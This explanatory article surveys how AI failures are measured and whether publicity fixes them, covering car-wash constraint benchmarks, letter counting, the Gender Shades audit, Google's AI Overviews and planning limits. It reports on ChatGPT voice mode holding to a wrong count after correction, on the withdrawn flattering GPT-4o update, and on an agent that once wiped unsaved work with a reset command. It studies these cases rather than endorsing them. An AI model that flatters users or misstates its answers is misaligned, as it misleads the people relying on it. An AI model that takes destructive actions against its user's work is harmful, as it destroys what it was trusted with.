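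These scores are for answers given without reasoning first. In Wunderlich's test, the same model had to give a reason as well as a choice, and it chose driving once in ten tries, so even its pass depended on how the tester asked the question.

### Pairs of questions that differ in one fact

A second question can show whether a model merely favours driving. Suppose the user wants to go to the same car wash to buy a gift card. The user no longer needs to bring the car, so walking is the sensible answer. If the model answers "drive" to both questions, the purpose of the trip has not affected its answer.

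Li and colleagues turned this into a measure. For each pair, pA is the chance that the model chooses the constrained action (here, driving) when the constraint holds. pR is the chance that it chooses the same action after the researchers remove the constraint. The difference is the model's selectivity:

S = pA − pR

A model that follows the constraint perfectly gets 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always says "drive" gets 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always says "walk" also gets 0. The model that always says "drive" would score 100% if it were tested only on the famous question.

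The team then built CORE-100, a benchmark of 100 such pairs, most of which differ by only a word or two. In one pair, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. Claude drafted the scenarios, but people decided which to keep. Five raters judged each version, and the team kept a pair only if at least four raters agreed on the best action in each version and the edit reversed that action. Two other people checked that nothing else had changed. The researchers finalised the set before showing any of it to the models. In July 2026 they asked each of ten models every question seven times, as a choice between two labelled options.

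GPT-5.4 chose the constrained action 92% of the time when the situation required it and 31% when it did not, so its selectivity was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The human raters scored about 0.87, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the pairs.

| | pA (constraint holds) | pR (constraint removed) | Selectivity | pA on car-wash-type questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
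| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – |

All ten models chose the constrained action when they didn't need to more often than they missed a real constraint. An ordinary test can't measure this error because it includes only questions where the constraint holds. If questions with and without the constraint count equally, GPT-5.4 was right in about 80% of cases ((0.92 + 0.69) ÷ 2), about 11 points below its ordinary score. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect ordinary score but came fourth on selectivity.

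The last column covers the 16 scenarios most like the original, in which something has to be at the destination. Averaged over the ten models, pA was 73% on these and at least 92% on every other type. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47% of the time on these and almost always on the others, so nearly all its errors were of the car wash type. In one scenario, the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on one's car, and the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

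GPT-5.4, then, was clearly still making the kind of mistake behind the viral question in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no such mistakes on these 16 scenarios. On the team's larger set of 500 looser questions, which models answered in their own words, Claude got 81% of the car-wash-type questions right and Gemini got 91%, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4. Both did much better than GPT-5.4, but neither was completely fixed.

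### Prompts and graders that seem to fix the problem

The difference between accuracy and selectivity also matters when trying to repair the failure. Li and colleagues tested an instruction to list, before answering, the conditions that must hold for the user's goal. It raised GPT-5.4's score on their larger set of questions from 65.8% to 74.8%. But on CORE-100 it raised pA by 0.004 and pR by 0.049, so selectivity fell by about 0.04. GPT-5.4 became slightly more inclined towards the constrained action, whether or not the situation called for it, and hardly any better at noticing real constraints.

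The same instruction raised the score by nine points on one set and not at all on the other, perhaps partly because of the scoring. The larger set counted a question as right only if all ten answers to it were right, so an instruction could raise the score just by making answers more consistent. A model that is right 90% of the time gets ten in a row about 35% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time does so about 60% of the time. The sets also differed in format and marking, and the paired versions in the larger set differed in much more than one fact. Li and colleagues do not attribute the mismatch to any single cause. GPT-5.4 gained on the larger set's questions both with and without the constraint, so the gain may have been a real improvement on those questions that did not carry over to controlled pairs.

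The total is more clearly misleading for Llama 4 Scout. The same instruction raised its overall score on the larger set from 51.2% to 57.8%, but its score on questions with a hidden constraint, which were the original problem, fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The whole gain came from questions without the constraint.

Another instruction was to imagine that the most obvious resource in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 then chose the constrained action far more often when nothing required it, and its selectivity dropped from 0.84 to about 0.53, while its ordinary accuracy barely changed. Of the twelve comparisons of more neutral prompts that the team had planned in advance, only one showed a statistically reliable gain in selectivity. DeepSeek R1 gained 0.04 when it had to break the goal into steps first.

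That prompt resembles the one that took Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 17 correct answers in Jo's experiment. Jo did not ask the matching question in which walking is right, so the experiment can't rule out that the prompt simply made the model more likely to recommend driving. The written task statements are evidence against this, since the model's answer varied with whether it had put the car or the person at the centre of the task, but they all concern one question.

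Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and the grader can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues tried GPT-5.4 as a grader. When its instructions included the constraint from the original version of a question, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the altered version as wrong. Without the constraint, it marked all 96 as right. A company that trained a model on the first set of marks would be teaching it to assume constraints where there are none.

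### Over-correction, or an older habit?

Over-correction means applying the lesson of a past failure where it does not hold. The needless choices in CORE-100 look like over-correction. They might arise if a company trains its model on many questions where driving is the surprising right answer, and the model learns to choose driving even when there is no need to.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, about five months before the car wash question went viral, yet it needlessly chose the constrained action 23% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, which is also older than the question, did so 24% of the time. These models cannot have learned the habit from that question. They may have acquired a general preference for the safer or more thorough option, which people who rate answers might well reward.

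To show that publicity made the habit worse, someone would need to run the same pairs on models that one company released before and after February 2026. The nearest comparison is between DeepSeek's R1 and its newer V4 Pro. From R1 to V4 Pro, pA on car-wash-type questions rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while needless choices overall stayed at 12%. A general fix would produce this pattern, but 16 scenarios are few and there is no evidence linking the improvement to the viral question.

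DeepSeek V4 Pro did far worse on a different test. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) introduced SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that rest on something impossible. A user might plan to carry water in a slotted spoon, or to fill a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request contains prices, times or distances (six numbers on average) that can lead the model to start calculating. The model passes if it points out the impossibility and declines to work out the plan. Of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding 54.8% of the traps. GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%, and V4 Pro only 14.4%.

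Wu and colleagues kept requests because strong models had failed on them, and when a model detected the trap in a request, they rewrote it to hide the trap better. The percentages therefore don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Critics' lists of failures are selected in a similar way, but less deliberately and on a smaller scale. The marking was also strict. An answer counted as a failure if it mentioned the impossibility early on but then produced the plan anyway, as 44% of the answers from GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did.

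Wu and colleagues, like Jo, found that the models usually had the knowledge they failed to apply. For the cases in which four models had noticed a trap but complied, they asked the models about the underlying fact without the story and the numbers, and each model got more than 90% right. A short instruction to check first whether a plan was feasible also raised scores on the full benchmark.

But SaliTrap doesn't pair its impossible requests with matching possible ones, so a model that objected to everything would avoid every trap. A warning that a request may be impossible could push a model towards objecting more. Given the CORE-100 results, a higher score on SaliTrap alone is weak evidence of better judgement.

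### Did the viral question get a quick fix?

Some people thought that companies had dealt with the car wash question almost at once. In IBM's article *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, company researcher Marina Danilevsky said the question would no longer work because it was on Reddit and models had learned it. The article reports no test of this claim.

Later polls suggest that it was wrong about most models. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, which was online by early June 2026, 36 of 49 models chose walking. In a second poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, models could answer in their own words, and by mid-June 22 had chosen walking and 12 driving. A smaller Opper poll with nearly the same wording, also titled *I want to wash my car*, asked six models whether to walk or "take my car", and all six said to take it.

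| | February, ten tries | Poll of 49 models | Poll with open answers | "Take my car" wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 right | Walk | Drive | Take the car |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 right | Walk | Drive | Not asked |
| Grok 4 | 10 right | Not asked | Walk | Not asked |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 right | Walk | Walk | Not asked |
| GPT-5.4 | Not asked | Walk | Walk | Take the car |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not asked | Drive | Walk | Not asked |
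| GPT-5.5 | Not asked | Walk | Drive | Not asked |

Each model answered only once per poll, so the individual results are not very reliable. A few odd answers also raise doubts about whether the named model really wrote each reply. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro and a Qwen coding model both recommended driving, in almost the same words, because a 50-metre walk would be physically demanding. The totals are more informative, and they make it unlikely that models in general had learned the answer. However, they include some very old models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, that nobody would expect a company to update.

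GPT-5.4 recommended walking in both of the larger polls but answered correctly when the question mentioned taking the car. A tester who tried only that wording might have wrongly announced a fix.

In one case, a model found the answer in the publicity itself. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which searches the web before it replies, recommended driving in the open poll and explained that the question was a known benchmark called the car wash test. It had found articles about the failure, which were enough for it to pass the famous question but would not help it with a new one about tyres.

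Reports of an overnight correction remain unproven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all ten of Wunderlich's tries in February and all 20 of Jo's later that month, and it again recommended walking in the June poll. But these tests used an API, so they could not have detected a patch to the app's system prompt. Only dated tests in the app, from before and after the supposed patch, could show whether the correction happened.

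A change of setting can also look like a fix. Chris Hay, another IBM researcher, said in the same article that the failing models were typically small or had their "thinking" switched off. Wunderlich's results partly support him. Grok 4.1 was right eight times in ten with reasoning on and never with it off. But Kimi K2 Thinking, which also reasons before answering, was right only twice.

Li and colleagues' answers from July are the latest of these results. Companies have released stronger models since, and those may well take the car into account. Showing that they do would require new pairs of questions, because the original has been on the web for most of a year.

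### Letter counting has a method that works for every word

The other famous example is the question of how many R's "strawberry" contains, which models often answered with two instead of three. It looks just as trivial but has a different cause. Before a language model receives text, software cuts it into tokens and replaces each with a number, so "strawberry" might arrive as three numbers standing for "str", "aw" and "berry". Nothing in the number for "berry" shows that it contains two R's. The model has to have learned each token's spelling from its training data, where people seldom discuss spelling. If it answers at once, it must also recall the spellings and add up the letters before it writes its first word.

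A model can avoid this problem by writing out the steps. If it first spells the word with the letters separated, each letter usually becomes its own token. It can then write a running count after each R and read off the last number. Anthropic told Claude to do this in its late-2024 system prompt. A model with a programming tool can also run a short program to count the letters.

Letter counting suits a general fix because the same procedure works for any word the model can spell. The car wash question has no such procedure. A model can list conditions step by step and still leave out the one that matters, because nobody can say in advance which unstated fact that will be.

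Testers can use pairs for letter counting too. A model that had learned only that berry names contain three R's would pass on "strawberry", "raspberry" and "cranberry" but fail on "blueberry", which has two.

Even a general fix helps only the people whose questions go to the repaired model. In September 2026 a content creator called Husk posted a video in which he asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many E's there are in "seventeen". It said three, although there are four. According to *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026), it spelled the word aloud correctly, repeated that there were three, and kept to that answer when Husk corrected it. Spelling the word was not enough to fix the error, because it kept no count as it went. It had also already given an answer, much like the reply in Jo's experiment that opened by recommending walking.

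ChatGPT had told Husk that it was running on GPT-6, then a new model. An OpenAI employee replied to the video that the voice mode used an older one, GPT-Live-1, which could pass difficult questions to a stronger model but had not done so here. The video therefore shows that a failure can stay in public view after a company has released a better model, because an older one still answers some users. It doesn't show whether GPT-6 can count letters. Husk asked why the software didn't pass the question on once a user had disputed the answer several times, and the employee conceded that this was a "good point".

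## Whether publicity causes the fix

Developers update their models so often that a failure may go away whether or not anyone complained about it. GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year. If updates came at random times at that rate, one would follow about one complaint in eleven within a week, and about seven in ten within three months, even if nobody at the company read the complaints.

So it says little that a fix came after publicity. The question is whether the failure would have gone anyway.

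### What would answer the question

The most direct method is to compare publicised failures with similar ones that nobody publicised, or companies that critics named with companies they did not:

effect of publicity = share of publicised failures fixed − share of similar unpublicised failures fixed

Suppose some testers find 200 failures, publish a randomly chosen half and keep the rest private. After six months, 70 of the published failures and 60 of the unpublished ones no longer occur. The testers could attribute about 10 fixes to publicity, rather than all 70, and with samples this small even that difference might be due to chance.

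The random choice matters because famous failures tend to be shorter, funnier and easier to repeat than others. A better model may get short questions right sooner than long ones even without publicity, which would make publicity look more effective than it is. Publicity could also look less effective than it is. If complaints about "strawberry" led a company to fix letter counting in general, the model would also start counting correctly in words that nobody had complained about. A comparison of famous and obscure words would then show no effect, although publicity had caused the whole improvement. Comparing different kinds of failure, or different companies, is safer.

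The other useful evidence is a developer's own record of what it changed and why. OpenAI's filter on Brian Hood's name, which followed his legal threat, is an easy case. Most records are less complete, and companies write them partly to reassure customers. Even an honest record gives only the reason for a change and can't establish whether the developer would have made it anyway.

### Companies named in an audit, and companies left out

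The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from face analysis, not from language models. In the Gender Shades audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three products that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++. The usual photo collections contained few dark-skinned people (about 5% in some cases), so the two researchers built a test set from pictures of members of parliament, 46% of whom were dark-skinned. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women.

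They announced the results in stages, much as security researchers do when they find a flaw in a company's software. They took their measurements in May 2017. On December 19 they sent the paper to the three companies, with the company names removed, and told them when it would become public. The New York Times reported the findings and the names on February 9, 2018. A website and a video followed, and when Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference later that month, she also reported IBM's updated results. Naming several competitors at once puts extra pressure on each, because a company that does nothing may soon look worse than its rivals.

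IBM released a new version 66 days after the December letter, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the test again on August 21, 2018. They added Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company, neither of which the first audit had named.

| | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, May 2017 | Same gap, August 2018 |
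|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4 points |

The named companies cut their error rates on darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, still misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of these women, roughly the rates the named companies had in 2017. If face analysis had simply been improving everywhere, Amazon and Kairos should have been doing better.

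The obvious weakness is that nobody measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved as much as the named companies from a worse start. This is hard to believe for Amazon. To match even the smallest drop in errors among the named companies, its software would have had to misclassify about 49% of darker-skinned women in 2017, which is about as accurate as a coin toss. Matching the largest drop would have required an error rate of about 62%. The worst of the named companies had misclassified roughly 35%. For Kairos, the equivalent figures are 40% and 53%, and the lower one is possible.

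Five companies is also a small sample. The three named ones had the three lowest error rates on darker-skinned women in August 2018, which would happen by chance one time in ten if naming made no difference. The auditors also did not choose at random which companies to name. Buolamwini and Gebru picked large suppliers, while Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police were using its product and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first audit. The founder of Kairos had published an article about the problem, so the publicity had reached that company too. Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation, though, because the auditors had not chosen the original three for their bad scores.

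Both rounds used the same photographs. The auditors had not shared them, but their paper contained enough information for a company to rebuild the set, and IBM tested itself on a replica. It reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, compared with the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. A company that tests its own fix can get a flattering result, without cheating, by choosing which answers to count.

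The improvement also did not extend to every other task that face software performs. A later American government study tested 189 algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

Still, IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, which supports a causal reading in two of the three cases. Given this and the arithmetic on Amazon, it seems likely that the audit at least brought the repairs forward. It is less clear how much of the effect came from publicity. IBM released its new version two weeks after the newspaper article, which is very little time to build and test one, so it had probably started when the private letter arrived. But the letter included a publication date, and nobody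 knows whether IBM would have hurried without one. Seven of the fifteen months between the two tests had also passed before any of the companies heard about the audit, so any improvements they made in those months had some other cause.

A language model would be harder to fix this way. The face software had one task with two possible answers, and the companies' statements suggest that they relied largely on more varied training photographs. There is no comparable set of missing examples that a company could buy to fix the car wash question.

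### The overnight corrections that did not happen

In March 2022 Gary Smith, a retired economics professor from Pomona College, believed OpenAI was correcting GPT-3's answers to his questions by hand. He had published some of its sillier replies that January. He had asked four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with one's eyes closed, and GPT-3 had said yes twice, no once, and once that it depended on whether he had a TV. On March 18 he asked twice more and got the same sensible warning both times. GPT-3's answers to a few of Marcus and Davis's old prompts had improved too.

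Smith's explanation, in Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion* (2022), was that contractors were cleaning up GPT-3's answers by hand. He based this on OpenAI's mention that about 40 contractors helped to train InstructGPT. To check, he made up new questions. Asked whether it is easier to catch a banana or an angry cat, GPT-3 chose the banana because bananas are smaller than cats. When he replaced the banana with a box, it chose the box because boxes are larger. Smith told one of his sons that the contractors would probably fix these answers soon, and the next day both made sense.

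GPT-3's answers to five other questions changed from evasive to definite overnight. On March 18, for example, it said that whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat depends on the situation, and on March 19 it recommended the match. When Smith then asked whether a box or a match is better for starting a fire, GPT-3 gave the evasive reply again, as one would expect if somebody had corrected only the published wording.

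Smith's test was more careful than most because he used new questions, predicted the result in advance and tried a variation. But he had not established that the same model was answering on both days. OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-3 on March 15, and its *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities* identifies the new text model as text-davinci-002. People who later put Smith's questions to both models found that his March 18 answers resembled those of the older model, text-davinci-001, and his March 19 answers resembled those of the newer one. He had probably switched models between the two days without noticing. If so, the "corrected" model was already available three days before he wrote his questions.

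OpenAI told a reporter that it "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers", and Smith publicly accepted that he had been mistaken. He was still puzzled, because he had repeated his questions on each of the two days and the answers had not varied within a day. That consistency counts against chance as the whole explanation, but it fits a change of model well. Chance also played some part, since other people who asked about the campfire several times in a row got a mixture of replies, some of which still allowed for the bat.

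By March 28 the answers had changed again. Smith asked GPT-3 once more whether he should use random numbers to grade his students. Its answer on March 19 had been a firm no, but now its answer was that no one answer fits all situations. A contractor would have had no reason to undo the earlier correction.

### Google's response to the glue and the rocks

Google's account of its AI Overviews, the search summaries that recommended glue on pizza in May 2024, is much better evidence that publicity can lead to changes. Google wrote that its staff had found patterns in examples from the previous two weeks and made more than a dozen technical improvements. These included limits on satire and forum posts, better detection of nonsensical questions, and extra restrictions on when health searches produce a summary.

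Google had tested the feature before launch, using samples of typical searches and staff who tried to make it fail. Typical searches would not have included how many rocks to eat, so Google might never have found this error without the publicity. Because the question was so unusual, the error had affected hardly anyone before it was publicised.

GZERO Media's *Google Search is making things up* cites a report by The Verge that Google was also removing some individual answers manually. This is consistent with Google's statement that it doesn't simply fix searches one by one, as long as it was making broader fixes too.

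The errors may also have become rarer because Google showed fewer summaries. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, quotes an estimate by the marketing company BrightEdge that the share of searches with an AI Overview fell from 84% to 15%. Google disputed the figures and said BrightEdge's searches were not representative. But if the figures were even roughly right, the number of bad summaries would have fallen by about 80% even if the remaining ones were no better.

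The glue advice reappeared within weeks. When a developer searched for how much glue to add to pizza, the summary again gave a quantity, and The Verge got the same result. The limit on forum posts could not have prevented this, because the summary was now based on news articles about the original mistake. When 9to5Google later tried the search, no summary appeared, so Google had apparently switched it off.

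Something similar happened in January 2026, after The Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews gave normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that these vary with a patient's age, sex and other circumstances. According to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*, the summaries disappeared for direct questions such as "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", but at first still appeared for "LFT reference range", the same query with a medical abbreviation. Storyboard18 reports that several hours later none of the reworded searches produced a summary, although Google still offered to answer them in its separate AI Mode.

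The timing suggests that the newspaper article very probably caused the change. The exact searches it reported stopped producing summaries while close variants still produced them, and a general update would be unlikely to affect one group but not the other. But Google had removed the answer from one place without necessarily improving it, and it had already announced extra protection for health searches in 2024.

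*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) checked 98,020 claims from summaries that Google produced in March and April 2026, and found that 11.0% had no support in the pages the summaries cited. Google had said in 2024 that it built the feature to show only information backed up by top web results. Two years after the company dealt with the famous examples, its summaries were still going beyond their sources. This doesn't mean that Google's changes failed, because an unsupported claim may still be true and there is no matching figure from 2024.

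### The withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 after what VentureBeat (2025) calls widespread reports of the problem. The company's own account lets us compare how it treated private and public warnings about the same model.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automatic tests looked good, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it. It changed its mind after two days of general use, which brought in a great deal of feedback, and later called the release the wrong decision.

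Publicity may have embarrassed OpenAI into withdrawing the update, but the public release also produced far more evidence than a few testers could. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI says it was monitoring early usage and internal signals as well as user feedback. It might have withdrawn the update on that evidence even if nobody had posted a screenshot. The record shows that mass use led OpenAI to act when internal doubts had not, but it doesn't separate the effect of private complaints from that of public ones.

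Going back to the old version was also a limited fix, because it removed only the flattery that the update had added and left any that GPT-4o already had. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for a while.

Any lasting effect of the episode is more likely to have come from changes to OpenAI's methods than from the rollback. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to adjust training and system prompts to discourage flattery. A few days later it added that it was building tests for flattery into its release process and would let behavioural problems block a launch, even when trials with users looked good. Such tests apply to every later model, whereas the rollback affected only one. But these were commitments, and even if OpenAI carried them out in full, it could still release a flattering model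 if the tests missed the kind of flattery that users encounter.

### Old failures replayed with and without their fixes

Neither Google nor OpenAI has published how its current system would behave without its old fixes. A small experiment from October 2026 tested this for coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands by itself. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) describes the files he keeps for his job applications, language study and deadlines, which several AI agents edit every day. Whenever an agent made a mistake that might recur, he added either a written rule for the agents to read or an automatic check, and noted the reason.

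He chose five of these mistakes. For each, he restored the files to their state just before the fix, made a second copy with only the fix added, and gave the agent the original task three times in each copy. The agent used Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Original failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old totals in the documentation after adding a file | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
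| Quoting a decision that a later note had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a long dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved work with a reset command | Automatic block | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined | Agent declined |

The record of causes would have been misleading for the reversed decision. The user added a rule because of the failure, and the failure is now absent, so anyone reading the log would credit the rule. But the current model read the latest note first in all three runs without the rule.

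With the old totals, by contrast, the newer model still made the mistake every time, and the automatic check made it go back and correct the numbers. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi thinks the difference is that such errors come more from the files than from the agent, because every new file makes some statement elsewhere out of date, however good the model is.

The fifth failure shows that a fix can also have no effect. Sonnet 5.5 declined the task because another rule barred it from starting inessential work near a deadline, and the computer's clock made the old deadlines look imminent. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the task and overestimated the time in two of three runs without the fix and two of three with it.

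These samples are tiny. A model that makes a mistake half the time will still complete three runs without a mistake one time in eight. The two zeros in the dash and reset rows are even weaker evidence about whether the fixes are necessary. Both copies contained a written ban on long dashes, and no run came close to using the reset command, so the block was never tested.

The evidence that newer models no longer have these failures is also indirect. The original mistakes came from other models (Claude Opus and agents running in Google's Antigravity), so Sonnet 5.5 might never have made some of them. The best comparison across versions is for the long dash. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 used it in 2 of 12 letters, while Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used it in none of 12. If the newer two models used it at the same rate as the older two, there would still be about an 11% chance of finding none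 in 12 letters.

This method, though, is close to ideal for the causal question, because it removes the fix and leaves everything else in place. The 30 main runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. An AI company could run the same test on a line in a system prompt or a filter each time it releases a new model. Testing a fix made through training would be harder, since the company would have to train a second model without it.

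Old fixes can also cause problems, which is a reason to check whether they are still needed. One of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's automatic blocks stopped a harmless edit because the text quoted a forbidden command. A timer he added to keep copies of the files up to date sometimes caused conflicts while agents were working. The fixes for out-of-date documentation were also narrow. Each new check stopped one form of the problem, and a different form appeared within one to nine days.

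### Reporting a flaw without going public

Computer security has long had a formal procedure for reporting flaws. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately, the company confirms and fixes it, and publication follows after an agreed period. The Gender Shades auditors followed this model, and Raji and Buolamwini recommend a similar one for biased AI systems. Every company that received the private report released a new version, but this was a single audit, and the researchers had a newspaper story to follow it. An ordinary user who reports a wrong answer has much less influence.

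For most ChatGPT users, the closest thing to a report is the thumbs-down button. OpenAI uses these clicks mainly in bulk, to compare versions of a model and as a reward in training. A click records that a user was dissatisfied, but not necessarily which sentence was false. That reward probably made the flattering update worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. A company can therefore make its product less truthful by acting on user feedback.

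Google's process for removing individual summaries covers those that break its content policies, such as harmful or obscene ones. Google found such violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique searches that produced a summary. Unless a newspaper writes about it, a summary that is merely wrong may not be fixed until Google improves the system more broadly.

Neither company's account of its 2024 or 2025 trouble includes the number of reports it received or the share that led to a change. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate how often private reports succeed, because they mostly see the ones that worked or whose senders went public. Bug trackers for downloadable models are public, but Yu and colleagues found that most of the confirmed failures there involve crashes and faulty settings, not false answers.

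Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's log is a one-person example of what a fuller record would contain. It lists 118 failures, with the date, the fix and whether the same kind of failure returned. He dealt with 57 by correcting only the affected document, 38 with a program or setting, and 23 with a written rule. The same kind of failure returned in 39 cases and did not return for at least a week in 8. He could not tell whether it had returned in the other 71.

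## Reasoning limits declared in papers and what later models did

Some research papers declare that language models cannot do a whole kind of task. Four of the best known came out between 2023 and 2025. Their tests can be explained in a few lines, and anyone can make new questions of the same kind. Researchers have since tried many such questions on newer models, and the results differ greatly across the four declared limits.

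### Planning with disguised words

In Blocksworld, a standard exercise in planning research, a hand that can hold one block at a time has to rearrange blocks on a table. If a blue block sits on an orange one and the goal is to reverse them, the solution takes four steps: lift the blue block, put it on the table, pick up the orange block and stack it on the blue one. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's models 600 problems like this, with three to five blocks each. GPT-4 solved 210 (35%). Fifty people tried one problem each, and 39 (78%) solved theirs.

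The team then changed the words and kept the rules. Picking up a block became "attack", lifting one block off another became "feast", and a block on top of another now "craves" it. The prompt still spelled out what each action required and what it changed, so a conventional planning program would not be affected. GPT-4 solved 1 of the 600 disguised problems, and none when random strings replaced the names. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its earlier successes probably came from matching patterns in familiar text, because reasoning should survive a change of names. (The 50 people saw only the ordinary version, and some of them might have struggled with objects that crave each other.)

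Attempts to help the models achieved little. GPT-3 had solved 6 of the ordinary problems, and still solved only 122 after fine-tuning on 1,000 others. GPT-4 still solved only about 10% of the problems with disguised words when a later prompt told it what every such word meant, so strange vocabulary was not its only difficulty.

The first large improvement came in September 2024 with o1-preview, an early version of o1 that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested it about a week after its release.

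| Solved out of 600 | Ordinary words | Disguised words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |

With plain prompts, no model without this training had solved as many as 5% of the disguised problems, and GPT-4 solved only 9% when its prompt made it track the state of the blocks at every step. But o1-preview solved only 26 of 110 longer problems, which were written in ordinary words and needed at least 20 steps each. Earlier models almost never recognised unsolvable problems. While o1-preview sometimes did, it also called 11.5% of the solvable random-string problems impossible.

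Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) and have since extended it to models from 2026. They took eight kinds of problem from an international planning competition, such as running lifts and pushing crates through a maze, and generated 45 new problems of each kind. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. The models could not use tools.

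| Solved out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as the best planner even when random strings replaced the meaningful names, although it needed vastly more computing power. Recognising the puzzles doesn't seem to explain its success. In its written reasoning, it often identified the underlying puzzle from its structure in four of the eight kinds of problem, so solutions in its training data might have helped it there. The random strings lowered its total by seven problems in those four kinds, and by the same number in the four it never identified.

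Other recent models still depend on familiar words. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) reported that renaming everything in Blocksworld cut the tested model's success rate from 67.5% to 40.0%. The best models have overcome the limit that Valmeekam and colleagues described in 2023, but a user cannot assume that any particular model has.

### Facts learned in one direction

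A person who learns that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can also say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3 could not. They fine-tuned it on made-up facts about fictitious celebrities, with each fact paraphrased 30 times.

| Order in the training sentences | Correct in the same order | Correct in the reverse order |
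|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After GPT-3 learned a fact stated with the name before the description, it was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one when given the description. Using larger models, more data or extra examples that showed other facts in both orders did not help.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked to name the child in each pair, it was right 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. As they acknowledged, this is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented celebrities, because OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid questions about private individuals. Outsiders also don't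 know how often its training data mentioned each parent first.

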